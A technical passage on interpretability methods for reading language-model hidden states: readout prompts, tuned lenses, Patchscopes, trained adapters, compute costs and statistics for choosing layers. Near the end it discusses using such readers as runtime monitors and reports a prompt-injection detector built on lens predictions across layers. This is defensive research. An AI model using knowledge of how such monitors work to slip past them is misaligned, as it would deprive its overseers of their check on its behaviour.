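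A version called Top-k+IS corrects for this by sampling from the remaining tokens. With p for the model's probabilities, q for the lens's and P for the model's total probability on its top k tokens, the loss is

sum over the top k of p ln(p/q) + (1 − P) × average over the sampled tokens of ln(p/q)

The samples come from the model's own distribution over the remaining tokens, so the loss equals the full KL divergence on average. The lens's probabilities still have to be correct over the whole vocabulary, which the software ensures by working through the vocabulary in chunks. The results for GPT-2 Small with r = 64 were:

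| Loss | Peak memory | Tokens per second | KL, final layer | KL, average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full KL | 16.3 GB | 60,800 | 0.043 | 0.600 |
| Top 256 tokens | 4.7 GB | 96,500 | 0.054 | 1.053 |
| Top 256 and 256 sampled | 8.2 GB | 50,900 | 0.067 | 0.637 |

Top-k is fast and works well at the last layer, but it nearly doubles the average divergence. Top-k+IS stays close to the full loss on average and halves the memory, but is somewhat slower.

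With these methods, Pettyjohn and colleagues trained 482 lenses for Llama-3.3-70B, six in each layer and two more. The six read the states before, within and after the layer, as well as the inputs and outputs of its components. Together, the lenses have 509 million trained values, compared with 5.4 billion for one full-sized lens per layer. The smaller matrices made the run possible. On a single GPU, the optimiser would need 388 GB for full-sized matrices at all 482 points, but it needs 6.1 GB for the smaller ones. Replacing full KL with Top-k+IS mattered much less at this scale. It lowered peak memory from 35.5 GB to 34.7 GB, and both fit on a 40 GB GPU.

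Training the lenses took about 360 hours on nodes of four A100 GPUs, or 1,440 GPU-hours, for about 98 million tokens. A single pass of readout-prompt training for all 80 layers would take about nine GPU-hours at the assumed speed, including one set of source runs. The prompts would need about 210 passes to use as many GPU-hours as the lenses, so they may well take less compute in total, but this is because the estimate uses only 10,000 examples. In lens training, each token is an example for all 482 lenses at once, while one example for one readout prompt takes a forward and a backward pass over 11 tokens.

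Few of OmniLens's savings carry over to readout prompts:

- **Smaller matrices.** A readout prompt has no matrix to shrink. Even a rank-64 lens for GPT-J would have 528,384 values, 13 times as many as a ten-vector prompt.
- **Cheaper KL.** A lens needs a distribution at every position in the text, a readout prompt at only one position in each reading run. From Pettyjohn and colleagues' estimate of 7 bytes per vocabulary score, the full loss for 32 runs on GPT-J takes about 11 MB.
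- **Shared source runs.** These carry over completely, because one forward pass through the source text gives the states for every layer.
- **Distributed training.** Splitting a frozen model across many GPUs works for both methods.

Gradient checkpointing also carries over. It saves memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again during the backward pass. OmniLens's code ignores the second computation to avoid counting the same states twice, but code for a readout prompt has to repeat the transplant during that second computation, or the gradients will be computed for a run without the source state.

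### Savings that leave the prompts unchanged

Storing the source states saves the most computation when training readout prompts. Pal instead collected them during training. If every reading run needs a full source run, the source runs account for about 96% of the computation. Storing the state for each of the 10,000 examples at all 28 layers takes 10,000 × 28 × 4,096 numbers, or 2.3 GB at 16 bits. Storing the target distributions would take another gigabyte, but the decoder can reproduce them from the final-layer states at the last supplied token, which take only 82 MB. A single pass for all layers then takes 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations instead of 1.8 × 10¹⁸, and further passes need no source runs.

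The software can also save operations in the reading runs by computing shared states only once. In any one training step, the states at positions 1 to 9 are the same for every text in the batch, and so is the state at position 10 up to the transplant. Each text needs separate computation only for the supplied token and for the layers above the transplant at position 10. With a batch of 32, this reduces the average from 11 tokens per text to about 1.8, so the reading runs need about a sixth of the operations. The backward pass adds up the gradients from all the texts at the shared positions, and the result is the same apart from rounding. Pal and colleagues don't describe doing this.

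The experimenter can also take several positions from each text, since a source run produces a state at every token. Ten positions per text would cut the number of source runs to a tenth. This would change the prompts slightly because the training data would be less varied, and the test positions should come from other texts. Together, the three reductions bring one pass for all of GPT-J's layers to about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ operations, a hundredth of the number needed without them.

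### Savings that change the prompts

Other shortcuts produce different prompts, which need to be tested to see whether they work equally well for reading the layers. Pal and colleagues trained a prompt for each layer and report no test of the shortcuts below. These shortcuts are proposals for readout, though some have support from related methods.

**Training prompts for every fourth layer** reduces 28 prompts to seven, and 80 to twenty. In GPT-J, starting at layer 2 (2, 6, 10, 14, 18, 22, 26) is better than starting at layer 4, which skips layer 14, where accuracy at N=1 peaked, and includes layer 28, where the state can't affect later tokens. The prompt for layer 28 is still worth training as a no-state control. On a new model, the experimenter doesn't know the peak in advance and may have to train prompts for some of the skipped layers afterwards.

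**Starting from a neighbouring layer's prompt** could reduce the number of passes. Belrose and colleagues found that a tuned lens trained for one layer usually works on nearby layers with only a modest loss of accuracy. In Pythia 12B, the loss was smaller when the two layers had more similar hidden states. Some later layers had a few dimensions with very large variance, and moving a lens from an early layer to one of these lost less accuracy than moving one in the opposite direction. This suggests training the prompts in order from the earliest layer to the last.

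But a lens has to match the format of a layer's states, whereas a readout prompt enters at the input and influences those states only indirectly, so the prompt may transfer better or worse than a lens does. The runs also have to happen one after another. And if each prompt inherits the strengths and weaknesses of the one before, the accuracy curve across the layers may look smoother than it should. Retraining the prompts for a few layers from random starts would show whether this has happened.

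**Reusing prompts on a fine-tuned model** could remove the need to train new ones for that model. Belrose and colleagues applied lenses trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it. On general text, these lenses diverged from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than lenses trained on Vicuna did, and on a set of conversations the difference was not significant. An experimenter could test the old readout prompts on the new model first and retrain only those that do badly.

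**Inserting the prompt at a later layer** shortens the backward pass, which can stop where the prompt enters. Liu and colleagues, who use this method, suspected that a soft prompt at the input learns poorly because the error signal loses information as it passes back through the frozen layers. But a prompt inserted too late has few layers left in which to affect the output. Their tests on RoBERTa-large, which has 24 layers, show both effects. The table gives the results for one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 training examples. Speed and memory are relative to training the whole model, and the predicted speeds come from the operation counts assumed above.

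| Prompt enters at | Predicted speed | Measured speed | Memory saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1.5× | 1.5× | 24.3% | 58.2% |
| Layer 7 | 1.7× | 1.6× | 43.0% | 63.2% |
| Layer 13 | 2.0× | 2.0× | 56.6% | 69.5% |
| Layer 19 | 2.4× | 2.5× | 71.5% | 62.6% |

The late prompts in this table come from a small network that produces a different prompt for each text from that text's hidden states. This would be unsuitable for readout, because information about the source text could also reach the reading run through the network. A late prompt that is the same for every text also helped, but less. With full training data, it raised the average score over ten classification tasks from 84.9 to 87.9, compared with 92.4 for training the whole model. Liu and colleagues did not test models with more than a billion parameters or tasks that involved writing text.

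For readout, the natural place to insert the vectors is right after layer l, together with the source state. The prompt positions then skip layers 1 to l, which saves about half the computation averaged over all layers. If the batch already shares those positions, the further saving is only about a quarter. The source state would immediately overwrite the last vector, so only nine of the ten could have any effect at any lookahead. The supplied tokens could no longer attend to the prompt in the lower layers, which would remove one way for the prompt to improve guesses without the state. The vectors could also be states that no input would produce at that layer, so a successful reading would be weaker evidence about the model's normal behaviour. Late insertion might make the prompts train faster or more reliably, which is a better reason to try it than the saved computation.

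**One small network for all layers** would take the layer number as input and produce the prompt for that layer. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) also uses small networks to produce prompts from numbers, though not for reading hidden states. In its chess task, the networks receive the players' ratings, and the prompt makes a language model predict the players' moves. In its pathfinding task, they receive the number of wasted and invalid moves that the path should contain. Each prompt vector has its own network with one hidden layer of 128 units.

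For GPT-J and ten vectors, this design would have about 5.3 million trained values, more than four times as many as 28 separate prompts. It would need a hidden layer of 26 units or fewer to have fewer parameters than the separate prompts. Each training step would still run the whole model forward and backward for one layer's transplant, so the network would reduce computation only if training on some layers reduced the number of steps needed for others. That is plausible for neighbouring layers, given how well lenses transfer between them.

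The main advantage of training a single network for all the layers would be having one run to supervise instead of 28. But the network might fit some layers better than others, and the resulting differences in accuracy would look like differences between the hidden states. Researchers could test for this by comparing the network with separately trained prompts at an early, a middle and a late layer before relying on it for the rest.

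## Choosing a single layer, and what is lost by it

Training a readout prompt for just one layer saves the most training. Pal and colleagues could identify layer 14 as GPT-J's best for N=1 because they had trained all 28 prompts. On a new model, nobody knows the best layer in advance, and finding it takes some of the training that using a single prompt was meant to save.

### Finding the layer

For a model with 28 layers, the search can go like this:

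1. Fix the question and the metric before training anything, for example "Which layer's prompt has the highest precision@1 at N=1?"
2. Set aside a validation set and a test set, drawn from different texts and from none of the training texts.
3. Train prompts for layers 2, 6, 10, 14, 18, 22 and 26, and score them on the validation set.
4. Train prompts for the three layers on either side of the best one. If that is layer 14, these are layers 11, 12, 13, 15, 16 and 17.
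5. Choose the layer with the highest validation score, and score its prompt once on the test set.

This takes 13 training runs instead of 28. It takes fewer if the best layer is at the edge of the grid, since layer 2 has only one layer below it.

The validation data can come from existing datasets. For example, the training data for Pal and colleagues' linear maps include 90,000 positions that were not used to train the prompts. The validation set should still exclude positions from the same text as any position used to train the prompts.

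The search relies on accuracy rising and falling smoothly with depth. If two distant layers on the grid score about the same, the experimenter should test the layers near each of them. A single low score between two high ones is more likely to be a failed training run than a real dip, and training again from a second random start will usually show which it is.

Subtracting the score of a control trained without a transplanted state doesn't change how the layers rank, because the same score is subtracted from each. It does show whether the top-ranked layer's state contributes anything.

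### How large a difference between layers has to be

With 1,000 test positions and an accuracy of 48%, the standard error is

√(0.48 × 0.52 / 1,000) = 0.0158

or about 1.6 percentage points. For the difference between two layers tested on separate samples, it would be about 2.2 points, so a lead of two points would mean little.

But every prompt faces the same positions, and many of these are easy or hard for all of them, so a paired test such as McNemar's can detect smaller differences. Suppose layer 14 gets 484 positions right and layer 15 gets 464. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the two disagree:

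| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Only layer 14 right | 40 | 160 |
| Only layer 15 right | 20 | 140 |
| Difference in accuracy | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.8 points | 1.7 points |
| p-value | 0.01 | 0.27 |

Detecting smaller differences takes more data. If two prompts disagree on 15% of positions, detecting a true difference of one percentage point with 80% probability takes about 12,000 positions. Reading that many positions takes less computation than one training pass for one layer, and all the layers can share the source runs.

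The best layer's score tends to overstate its accuracy, because the layer was chosen partly for its luck on that sample. If all 28 layers had a true accuracy of 48% and their errors were independent, the best would score about 51% on average. Real layers differ in accuracy and their errors overlap, so the bias is usually smaller. It is about one percentage point for five equally good layers when any two disagree on 150 of 1,000 positions. Scoring the chosen prompt on new data removes this bias.

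The paired test treats the trained prompts as fixed, so it doesn't measure the variation between training runs. Layer 14 might beat layer 15 from one random start and lose from another. Retraining the prompts for the leading layers from two or three more random starts shows whether the order is stable. If it isn't, the result is a range, such as "layers 12 to 16", and any layer in that range is an acceptable choice.

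### Nested cross-validation with little data

It is hard to set aside a separate validation set when there are only a few hundred examples. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, had 444 programming tasks. The study tested whether a linear classifier could predict, from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, if the code that Qwen3-4B-Instruct was about to write would pass its tests. It used the last eight of the model's 36 layers.

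Di Cicco chose the layer by nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole selection inside each training set:

1. Split the tasks at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Divide the training part into five folds. For each layer and each setting of the classifier's regularisation, train on four folds and score on the fifth, in all five ways.
3. Take the layer and setting with the best average score, and retrain on the whole training part.
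4. Score the result once on the 20% held out in step 1.
5. Repeat with 50 different splits and average the test scores.

The average test AUROC was 0.881, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.008. A classifier that knew only the length of the prompt reached 0.657. The chosen layer changed from split to split:

| Layer | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
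| Times chosen, of 50 | 13 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Layer 30 won most often, but in fewer than a third of the splits, so the 0.881 is the score of the selection procedure, not of layer 30. The cross-validated AUROCs of all eight layers lie between 0.873 and 0.878, and Di Cicco describes layer 30 as the peak of a shallow plateau. Layer 29, the earliest one tested, scores almost as well, so the plateau may well extend to earlier layers, and the true peak could be at an untested layer.

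Linear classifiers train in seconds, so repeating the selection 50 times takes little compute. The same design for readout prompts at 28 layers would take 50 × 5 × 28 = 7,000 training runs before any retraining. With thousands of text positions available, a single validation set is the better choice.

### What a peak in the middle means

Pal and colleagues suggest that the peak at layer 14 shows where GPT-J encodes information about later tokens. But the choice of layer affects a readout prompt's score in two other ways.

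A state from an early layer contains less information from its context. In the source run, later layers would add more information from "Madison Square Garden" to the state at "in". After the transplant, this is no longer possible because the reading run doesn't include the source text. A state from a late layer contains more context, but fewer layers remain to read it.

These two effects can produce a middle peak by themselves. Suppose that the state at layer l contains a share l/28 of the information about "York", and that the remaining layers can extract a share (28 − l)/28 of what it contains. The amount recovered is the product:

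| Layer | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the state | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Share the reader can extract | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Share recovered | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0 |

Reading works best at layer 14, even though the information keeps growing up to layer 28. The numbers are invented, and the peak matches GPT-J's because the two shares were made symmetrical. If the state were complete by layer 7 and seven layers were enough to read it, the curve would be flat from layer 7 to layer 21.

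*Patchscopes* proposes another reason why late transplants do worse. When the model generates several tokens, the later ones can still attend to the placeholder's original states in the layers below the transplant, which may contaminate the result. With a transplant after layer 24 in GPT-J, "New" can attend to the prompt's own state at position M in 24 layers and to the source state in only four. Training can make the prompt's own state harmless or even useful, but a fixed prompt can't be adjusted in this way.

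A linear map avoids both problems, because it applies the same amount of computation to a state from any layer. In the same model and on the same test positions, Pal and colleagues' linear map to the hidden state scored 4.5 points lower at layer 14 than at its best layer, so it appears to peak at a different layer. Part of the gap may be due to chance, because the best layer is the highest-scoring of 28.

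### A linear map that does best in late layers

Stronger evidence comes from *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026), which studies the choice between "a" and "an". A model has to write the article before the next word, but the right choice depends on how that word sounds. The study tested whether the state just before the article already predicts the word after it, which is the N=1 question limited to text where an indefinite article comes next.

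For each layer, Kim and Lee trained a linear map from the state before the article to the final-layer state at the article. The model's own decoder then turned the map's output into a prediction. The training loss was the KL divergence from the model's real output. The data came from Wikipedia, and they kept only cases where the model correctly predicted both the article and the following word. They counted a prediction as correct if the following word's first token was among the map's top five.

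In three models with one to three billion parameters, the forecasts were best in late layers, where they reached about 90%. Larger models and other languages gave similar results:

| Model and language | Best layer | Forecast correct | Random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, English | 80 of 80 | 81.8% | 45.1% |
| Lucie-7B, French | final | 94.8% | 57.0% |
| Minerva-7B, Italian | 31 | 91.4% | 36.9% |

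The last column gives the score for maps trained and tested at randomly chosen words instead of articles. A map may do fairly well there because the final state contains a lot of information about the next token. For example, "particles" is a good guess after "sub-atomic". This shortcut helps little after "a", which almost any noun or adjective can follow.

The percentages aren't comparable with the readout prompt's 48.4%, because the text, filter and metric all differ, but the position of the peak is still informative. In the 70B model and in French, the forecast was best in the final layer, where a readout prompt can recover nothing beyond N=0. A low score for a late readout prompt therefore doesn't prove that the model has erased the information.

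The choice of article depends on the next word, so holding that word in the state until the article is settled helps the model predict the article. Most text offers no such benefit, so it would go too far to conclude that GPT-J keeps "York" to the end. On the 70B model, Kim and Lee saved computation by testing only every second layer from 40 upwards, so a peak in the lower half can be ruled out only by analogy with the smaller models.

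An experiment on GPT-J could separate the two explanations by giving every state the same number of layers to process it. The states would come from layers 8, 14, 20 and 26, but they would always be transplanted after layer 8, with a separate prompt trained for each source layer. If accuracy kept rising with the source layer, the decline after layer 14 would be due to later states having fewer layers left to process them. If accuracy fell, the result would be ambiguous, because the later states might be less informative or might be in the wrong format for layer 9. A small trained map could correct the format, but it would be another component that can learn to guess.

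### The best layer for other targets

In GPT-J, the best layer to read is 14 when the target is the token after next and 28 when it is the next token. The model, the data and the type of reader are the same in both cases, so the target alone accounts for the difference.

Descriptions of named entities are readable much earlier. *Patchscopes* reports an experiment on Vicuna 13B that transplants the state at the last token of a name into a prompt containing three names with their descriptions. The model then writes a description for the fourth. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", the early layers gave:

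| Layer | Description |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | Country in Europe |
| 4 | Title held by female sovereigns or by queens consort |
| 5 | Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, first wife of Prince Charles |

At layer 1, the state at "Wales" seems to contain little more than that word, and the next few layers add the earlier words. In an experiment on 200 well-known and 200 obscure names, which covered only the first ten layers, similarity to the Wikipedia descriptions increased over the first five layers and then slowly decreased. Someone who kept only layer 14 could read that the state refers to Diana, but not how the model reached that result.

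The importance of the layer varies even between closely related targets. *Patchscopes* also tested how well single states of GPT-J reveal attributes of the thing they refer to. Averaged over the source layers, accuracy was 91.9% for whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas, with a standard deviation of only 1.7 points, so almost any layer would do. For the colour of the inside of a fruit, accuracy was 38.0% with a standard deviation of 18.7 points, so a poor choice of layer could greatly reduce it.

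For these attribute scores, an answer counted as correct if it appeared with any of the possible target layers, so a user who must choose one target layer beforehand should expect lower scores. The same applies to the paper's experiment on two-step questions, where transplants answered 50% of 46 questions if success at any combination of source and target layer counted.

Searching through pairs of source and target layers until the output looks sensible selects for what the experimenter expected to see. With InSPEcT, a method for describing soft prompts, Ramati and colleagues could choose from 1,024 such pairs in a model with 32 layers, and most pairs gave nonsense in the later tests on Llama 3.1 8B. If each useless pair had a 0.5% chance of producing a plausible description by accident, the chance of getting at least one from 1,024 useless pairs would be over 99%. It is safer to choose the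 pair using soft prompts whose tasks are known, and then leave it unchanged for the prompt under study.

### Where to read and where to intervene

Researchers often look for a layer where they can change the model's behaviour, but the best layer for reading may be the wrong one for this.

Kim and Lee tested both on the same states. They had found a direction in the model's token vectors that separates words starting with a vowel sound from those starting with a consonant sound. They used the forecasting map in reverse to find the corresponding direction in the state before the article, then changed only the state's component along that direction. If the model was about to write "a", they set the component to its average value before "an", and vice versa.

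The change reversed the article in up to 84–90% of cases in the three small models, and in 86.1% of cases at layer 78 of the 70B model. It worked only in the last layers, starting at a later layer than the one where the forecast became readable. At the layers in between, an experimenter can read the forecast but can't use it to control the article, at least not along this direction, possibly because the following layers rebuild the forecast from other parts of the state or from earlier tokens.

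Pettyjohn and colleagues found a similar mismatch between parts of a layer. They used OmniLens to look for toxic words in the readings of six types of component in an eight-billion-parameter model. They then subtracted a toxicity direction from each type to see which change made the output less toxic. The MLP outputs had the least toxic readings, but changing them reduced toxicity the most. The MLP inputs had highly toxic readings, and changing them made the model's output worse.

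The rankings for detection and intervention had a correlation of −0.43. If this was calculated over the six component types, a correlation at least as strong would occur by chance about 40% of the time. The individual cases are therefore better evidence than the overall trend. They show that a clear reading doesn't reliably indicate where an intervention will work, but they don't show that a weak reading is a better indicator.

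In another of their tests, a lens did help choose the layer. The task was to answer questions that combine two facts, and the intervention added the missing intermediate fact to the hidden state at one layer. With a deliberately strong intervention, intervening at the layer chosen with the lens achieved 61% of the largest possible gain in the 8B model and 82% in a 70B model. Always intervening at the final layer achieved 34% and 66%. A lens reading can narrow the search, but the experimenter still has to try several layers to find the best one.

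### What one layer provides and what it hides

A single readout prompt for GPT-J takes up 82 KB at 16 bits, and anyone with the same model can load it and use it immediately. It has one accuracy figure and gives one reading per token, so users don't have to decide which of 28 readings to trust, and they can easily compare texts or track a model during fine-tuning.

Pal and colleagues' display for "Marty McFly from" gives an idea of the cost. If they had kept only layer 14, the display would have consisted of these five cells:

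| Token | Reading at layer 14 |
|---|---|
| Mart | a line break, then `" id="` |
| y | ellDonough, |
| Mc | Bride, then line breaks and "The" |
| Fly | movie Marty McFly |
| from | movie movie, then unreadable characters |

The layer that is best on average is a poor choice for this text. Its reading at "from" suggests a film but leaves out the title, which appears in the later layers, and the places, which appear in the early ones.

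The display also shows why neighbouring layers are useful. At "Mc", the reading alternates between "Lean" at layers 11 and 13 and "Bride" at layers 12 and 14. This suggests that the state points to some surname beginning with "Mc", and that the prompts fill in a common one. A reader who saw only layer 14 could not tell that the reading was unstable, and might conclude that GPT-J expects the name McBride.

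Low confidence is some sign that a reading is wrong, since the readings were more accurate when the model's confidence was high. But checking confidence would miss a confident guess from the supplied tokens, which a comparison with the next layer's reading might catch.

### Choosing for a monitor, a mechanism or exploration

The amount of computation per reading matters most for a monitor, which reads states while the model is in use. A rough estimate for GPT-J expresses the computation for a four-token reading of one state as an equivalent number of extra tokens. If the software has stored the prompt's own states, the first token needs only the layers above the transplant, and each of the other three needs a full pass.

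| Layers read | Extra computation per monitored token |
|---|---|
| Layer 14 | 3.5 token passes |
| Seven spaced layers, from 2 to 26 | 24.5 |
| All 28 layers | 97.5 |

A monitor that read every token, even at a single layer, would more than quadruple the compute needed to run the model. Reading only the last token of each sentence is more realistic.

The right number of layers depends on the use:

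| Use | One layer | A few spaced layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Enough for a known signal with a tested threshold | Adds a check on unstable readings | Worth the cost if the pattern across layers is the signal |
| Study of one mechanism | Enough to show that a state contains something | Usually the best start, with more layers where the readings change | Needed to locate a change exactly |
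| Exploration | Likely to miss what it is looking for | A cheap first look | The best choice if the budget allows |

One reason to use every layer is to detect prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a text are meant to take over the model. Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which a detector is trained on the sequences of lens predictions across the layers for clean prompts, then flags prompts with unusual sequences. Its AUROC averaged 0.997 on five tasks. On two harder tasks with a 70B model, it was 0.80 and 0.67, compared with 0.68 and 0.56 for the logit lens. These detectors use lenses that need little compute. A monitor based on readout prompts would have to be useful enough to justify nearly a hundred token passes for each token it checks.

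Kim and Lee, for example, used a spaced grid to study a mechanism in the 70B model. In smaller models the effects had been strongest in the upper half, so Kim and Lee tested 21 of the 80 layers, all from that half. The grid was fine enough to show that steering starts to work at a later layer than forecasting. But it would have missed an unexpected effect at layer 20, so a grid for exploration should cover the whole depth.

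### Testing whether one prompt works at several layers

The choice between one prompt and many would be easier if a prompt trained for one layer could read others. The test requires no further training if prompts for several layers already exist. For every pair of layers i and j:

1. Take the source state after layer j.
2. Run the model on the prompt trained for layer i.
3. Transplant the state after layer j, where it came from, and record the accuracy.

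The state stays at its own depth and only the prompt changes. For GPT-J, this gives a table of 28 × 28 = 784 scores. With 1,000 positions per score, the reading runs take about 17 minutes at the speed assumed in the training estimates.

The score of prompt i at layer j should be compared with the score of layer j's own prompt, which is in the same column. If the prompt for layer 14 scored 47% at layer 12, and layer 12's own prompt scored 48%, the layer 14 prompt would serve both layers, and perhaps a whole block of them. If it scored 30% at layer 12, either the two prompts would be doing different things or training would have fitted each one closely to its own layer.

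A prompt can also score high by guessing well from the supplied tokens, which works equally well at every layer. The prompt for layer 28 is the no-state control, so its scores at the other layers indicate how much a prompt can achieve without having learned to read states. Rerunning each pair with states from unrelated texts would correct for guessing more exactly.

There appears to be no published test of whether readout prompts transfer between layers. The closest results, which use other readers, make transfer between neighbouring layers plausible. Belrose and colleagues found that a tuned lens usually works on nearby layers with a modest loss. *Patchscopes* describes moving states from a smaller model to a larger one of the same family, with a trained linear map between them. Next-token precision was highest when the source and target layers were at corresponding depths.

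If the transfer did work, a single prompt trained at layer 14 could read all the middle layers and show how the computation develops across them, without further training. Its readings would still need checking against those of a few prompts trained for their own layers, because a gradual loss of the prompt's accuracy away from layer 14 would look just like information fading from the states.

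## Other ways to read a hidden state, and when to prefer them

A readout prompt is a trained context that a frozen model uses to read a hidden state, which is left unchanged. Other methods need no training, train a small map that translates the state, or change the weights of the model that reads it. Methods also differ in whether one reader works for several layers, and in whether the output is a single token, a sequence of tokens or a description in plain English.

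### Patchscopes and prompts that need no training

*Patchscopes* treats many of these readers as settings of one procedure. A text, a token position, a model and a layer identify the source state. For the reading run, the experimenter chooses a prompt, a position in it, a model, the layer at which the state goes in, and a function f that may transform the state on the way. Familiar readers differ in only a few of these choices:

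| Reader | Where the state goes in | Change to the state | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Last layer | None | Irrelevant |
| Tuned lens | Last layer | Trained matrix and vector | Irrelevant |
| Fixed prompt | Same layer as the source | None | Written by hand |
| Readout prompt | Same layer as the source | None | Trained vectors |
| Token-identity prompt | Same layer as the source | None | Repeated random tokens |
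| Attribute prompt | Any layer | None | For example, "The largest city in x" |

The prompt is irrelevant to the two lenses because they insert the state after the last layer, where only the decoder processes it. *Patchscopes* lists Future Lens as a single setting with a linear map and a fixed or learned prompt, but Pal and colleagues tested the maps and prompts separately. Their linear maps use no prompt, and their prompts receive the state unchanged. The scheme also makes untested combinations easy to see. For instance, neither paper tested a trained prompt with a trained map.

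The token-identity prompt is the paper's own method for reading next-token predictions. It lists a few random tokens, each written twice with an arrow between, and ends with the placeholder x, as in "lamp→lamp; seven→seven; river→river; x". As with any fixed prompt, the experimenter transplants the source state into x at the layer it came from, then reads the output distribution at x.

The repetitions are meant to encourage the model to express whatever is at the last position. But the prompt as written also makes an arrow the likely next token, so the reading is correct only if the state's own prediction outweighs the pattern. This may be partly why the prompt does poorly with early states, which contain less of that prediction.

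*Patchscopes* compared this prompt with the logit lens and a trained lens on 2,000 texts from the Pile, using GPT-J and three models with 12 or 13 billion parameters. From layer 10 upwards, the prompt had the best precision@1 and surprisal in all four models, with a gain of up to 98% (presumably relative) in layers 18 to 22. Below layer 10, it did about as well as the logit lens and slightly worse than the trained lens. Five different sets of random tokens gave similar results in LLaMA2 13B. A prompt with only padding before the placeholder did worse overall, so the repetitions do more than let the remaining layers run.

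The comparison probably understates what a tuned lens can do. This experiment fits the lens as a linear regression that minimises the squared distance to the final state, whereas Belrose and colleagues train theirs on the KL divergence of the output. The regression also had only 10,000 examples. For GPT-J, it uses 4,097 coefficients to predict each number in the final state, so it had fewer than three examples per coefficient.

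Attribute prompts extend the same idea to facts about a named thing. To test whether the state at "States" in "United States" gives access to the country's largest city, the experimenter transplants it into the x of "The largest city in x" and looks for the answer in the next 20 tokens. On twelve such tasks with GPT-J, the prompts clearly beat a trained linear probe in six and clearly lost in one. For the chief executive of a company, they scored 47.8%, against 5.0% for the probe. But six of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples for training a probe, and the prompts had an advantage because they were tried at every target layer. The result shows that a written question can be a low-effort alternative to a probe when examples are scarce, but it is weaker evidence that the question extracts more from the state.

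These experiments don't test later tokens separately. Pal and colleagues' hand-written prompts matched their trained ones at N=0 but did much worse at N=1, so a repetition prompt that reads "New" well may still miss "York".

### Training a small map on the state

Untrained transplants generally give the reading model an input unlike those it learned to process, which Barez and colleagues describe as an out-of-distribution problem. One remedy is to translate the state before inserting it. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) do this by training only the function f, which they call an adapter, while keeping the model frozen and the prompt fixed.

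Their prompt asks 'What is the meaning of "x"?' and begins the answer for the model, so that it continues with a description. The translated state replaces the embedding of x at the input, whatever layer it came from. Training needs pairs of a vector and a correct description, and reduces the cross-entropy on the description's tokens. Pepper and colleagues used two kinds of vector:

- Feature directions come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that express a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set. Other researchers had already used language models to label these directions.
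- Topic vectors come from prompts such as "Tell me about bananas". They are the state at the end of the prompt minus the average state over all topics. The dataset has 49,637 Wikipedia topics, each with several descriptions.

The simplest useful adapter is

f(h) = αh + b

where α is one trained number and b is one trained vector. Larger adapters add a low-rank matrix or replace α with a full matrix. These are the validation losses for Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 19:

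| Map | Trained values | Loss, SAE features | Loss, topic vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.834 | 3.858 |
| α only | 1 | 4.543 | 3.523 |
| α and b | 4,097 | 1.787 | 1.366 |
| α, b and a rank-64 matrix | 528,000 | 1.619 | 1.205 |
| b and a rank-64 matrix | 528,000 | 1.646 | 1.247 |
| b and a full matrix | 16.8 million | 1.743 | 1.160 |

The vector b accounts for about 85% of the best improvement on SAE features. Much of this probably comes from style, since an adapter can lower its loss by learning how the labels are phrased, without reading anything from the state. When Pepper and colleagues trained an adapter on descriptions in capital letters, it produced descriptions in capitals too, and an adapter given a vector of zeros produces generic descriptions typical of its training data.

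Retrieval is a better test, because a generic description doesn't identify a topic. With one attempt per vector, the full matrix led to the correct topic among nearly 50,000 in 82.9% of cases, compared with 0.04% for the same prompt without a map. Pepper and colleagues also report 93.7%, but that counts the best of six attempts at different input scales, selected using the correct answer. A user who doesn't know the answer should expect something closer to 82.9%.

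The full matrix overfits on SAE features. Its training loss fell to 0.64 while its validation loss stayed at 1.743. Stopping early did not help, because the rank-64 version was already ahead after one pass through the data. Pepper and colleagues call the overfitting catastrophic, though 1.743 is still slightly better than the validation loss of the 4,097-value map. The cause seems to be the geometry of the vectors. About 200 dimensions contain over 90% of the variance of the topic vectors, which restricts what a full matrix can learn from them, while the SAE features spread over nearly all 4,096. The number of labels per vector does not seem to be the cause, since the full matrix still overfit with six labels for each SAE feature and still worked with one for each topic vector.

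The harm from using a full matrix is clearer on kinds of vector the adapter wasn't trained on. Pepper and colleagues tested descriptions of SAE features by having the model write texts that fit each description and counting how often the feature became active. For one set of features, adapters trained on topics scored 39.3% with α and b and 22.1% with a full matrix. The prompt without any map scored 30.1%, so training a full matrix was worse than no training.

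But small maps aren't always enough. On topic retrieval with Qwen-2.5-7B, α and b alone reached only 8.3%, while adding a rank-64 matrix reached 51.3% and a full matrix reached 52.6%. A sensible approach for a new model is to start with the rank-64 version and compare it with the smaller and larger maps on held-out data.

The trained adapters can improve on their own training labels. In Llama-3.3-70B, their descriptions of SAE features scored 69.7%, while the original labels scored 50.0% and the best of several paraphrases scored 60.4%. An adapter fitted to thousands of noisy labels can plausibly average out some of their errors. For one feature, the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet" scored 2%, while an adapter's description, "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", scored 100%. Pepper and colleagues say they picked this example for effect.

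### How adapters compare with soft prompts

Pepper and colleagues liken choosing between an adapter and a fine-tuned decoder to choosing between a soft prompt and fine-tuning. An adapter changes only what enters the model, so the interpreter stays identical to the model under study. They also suggest that b works mainly as a soft token that steers the model towards describing things.

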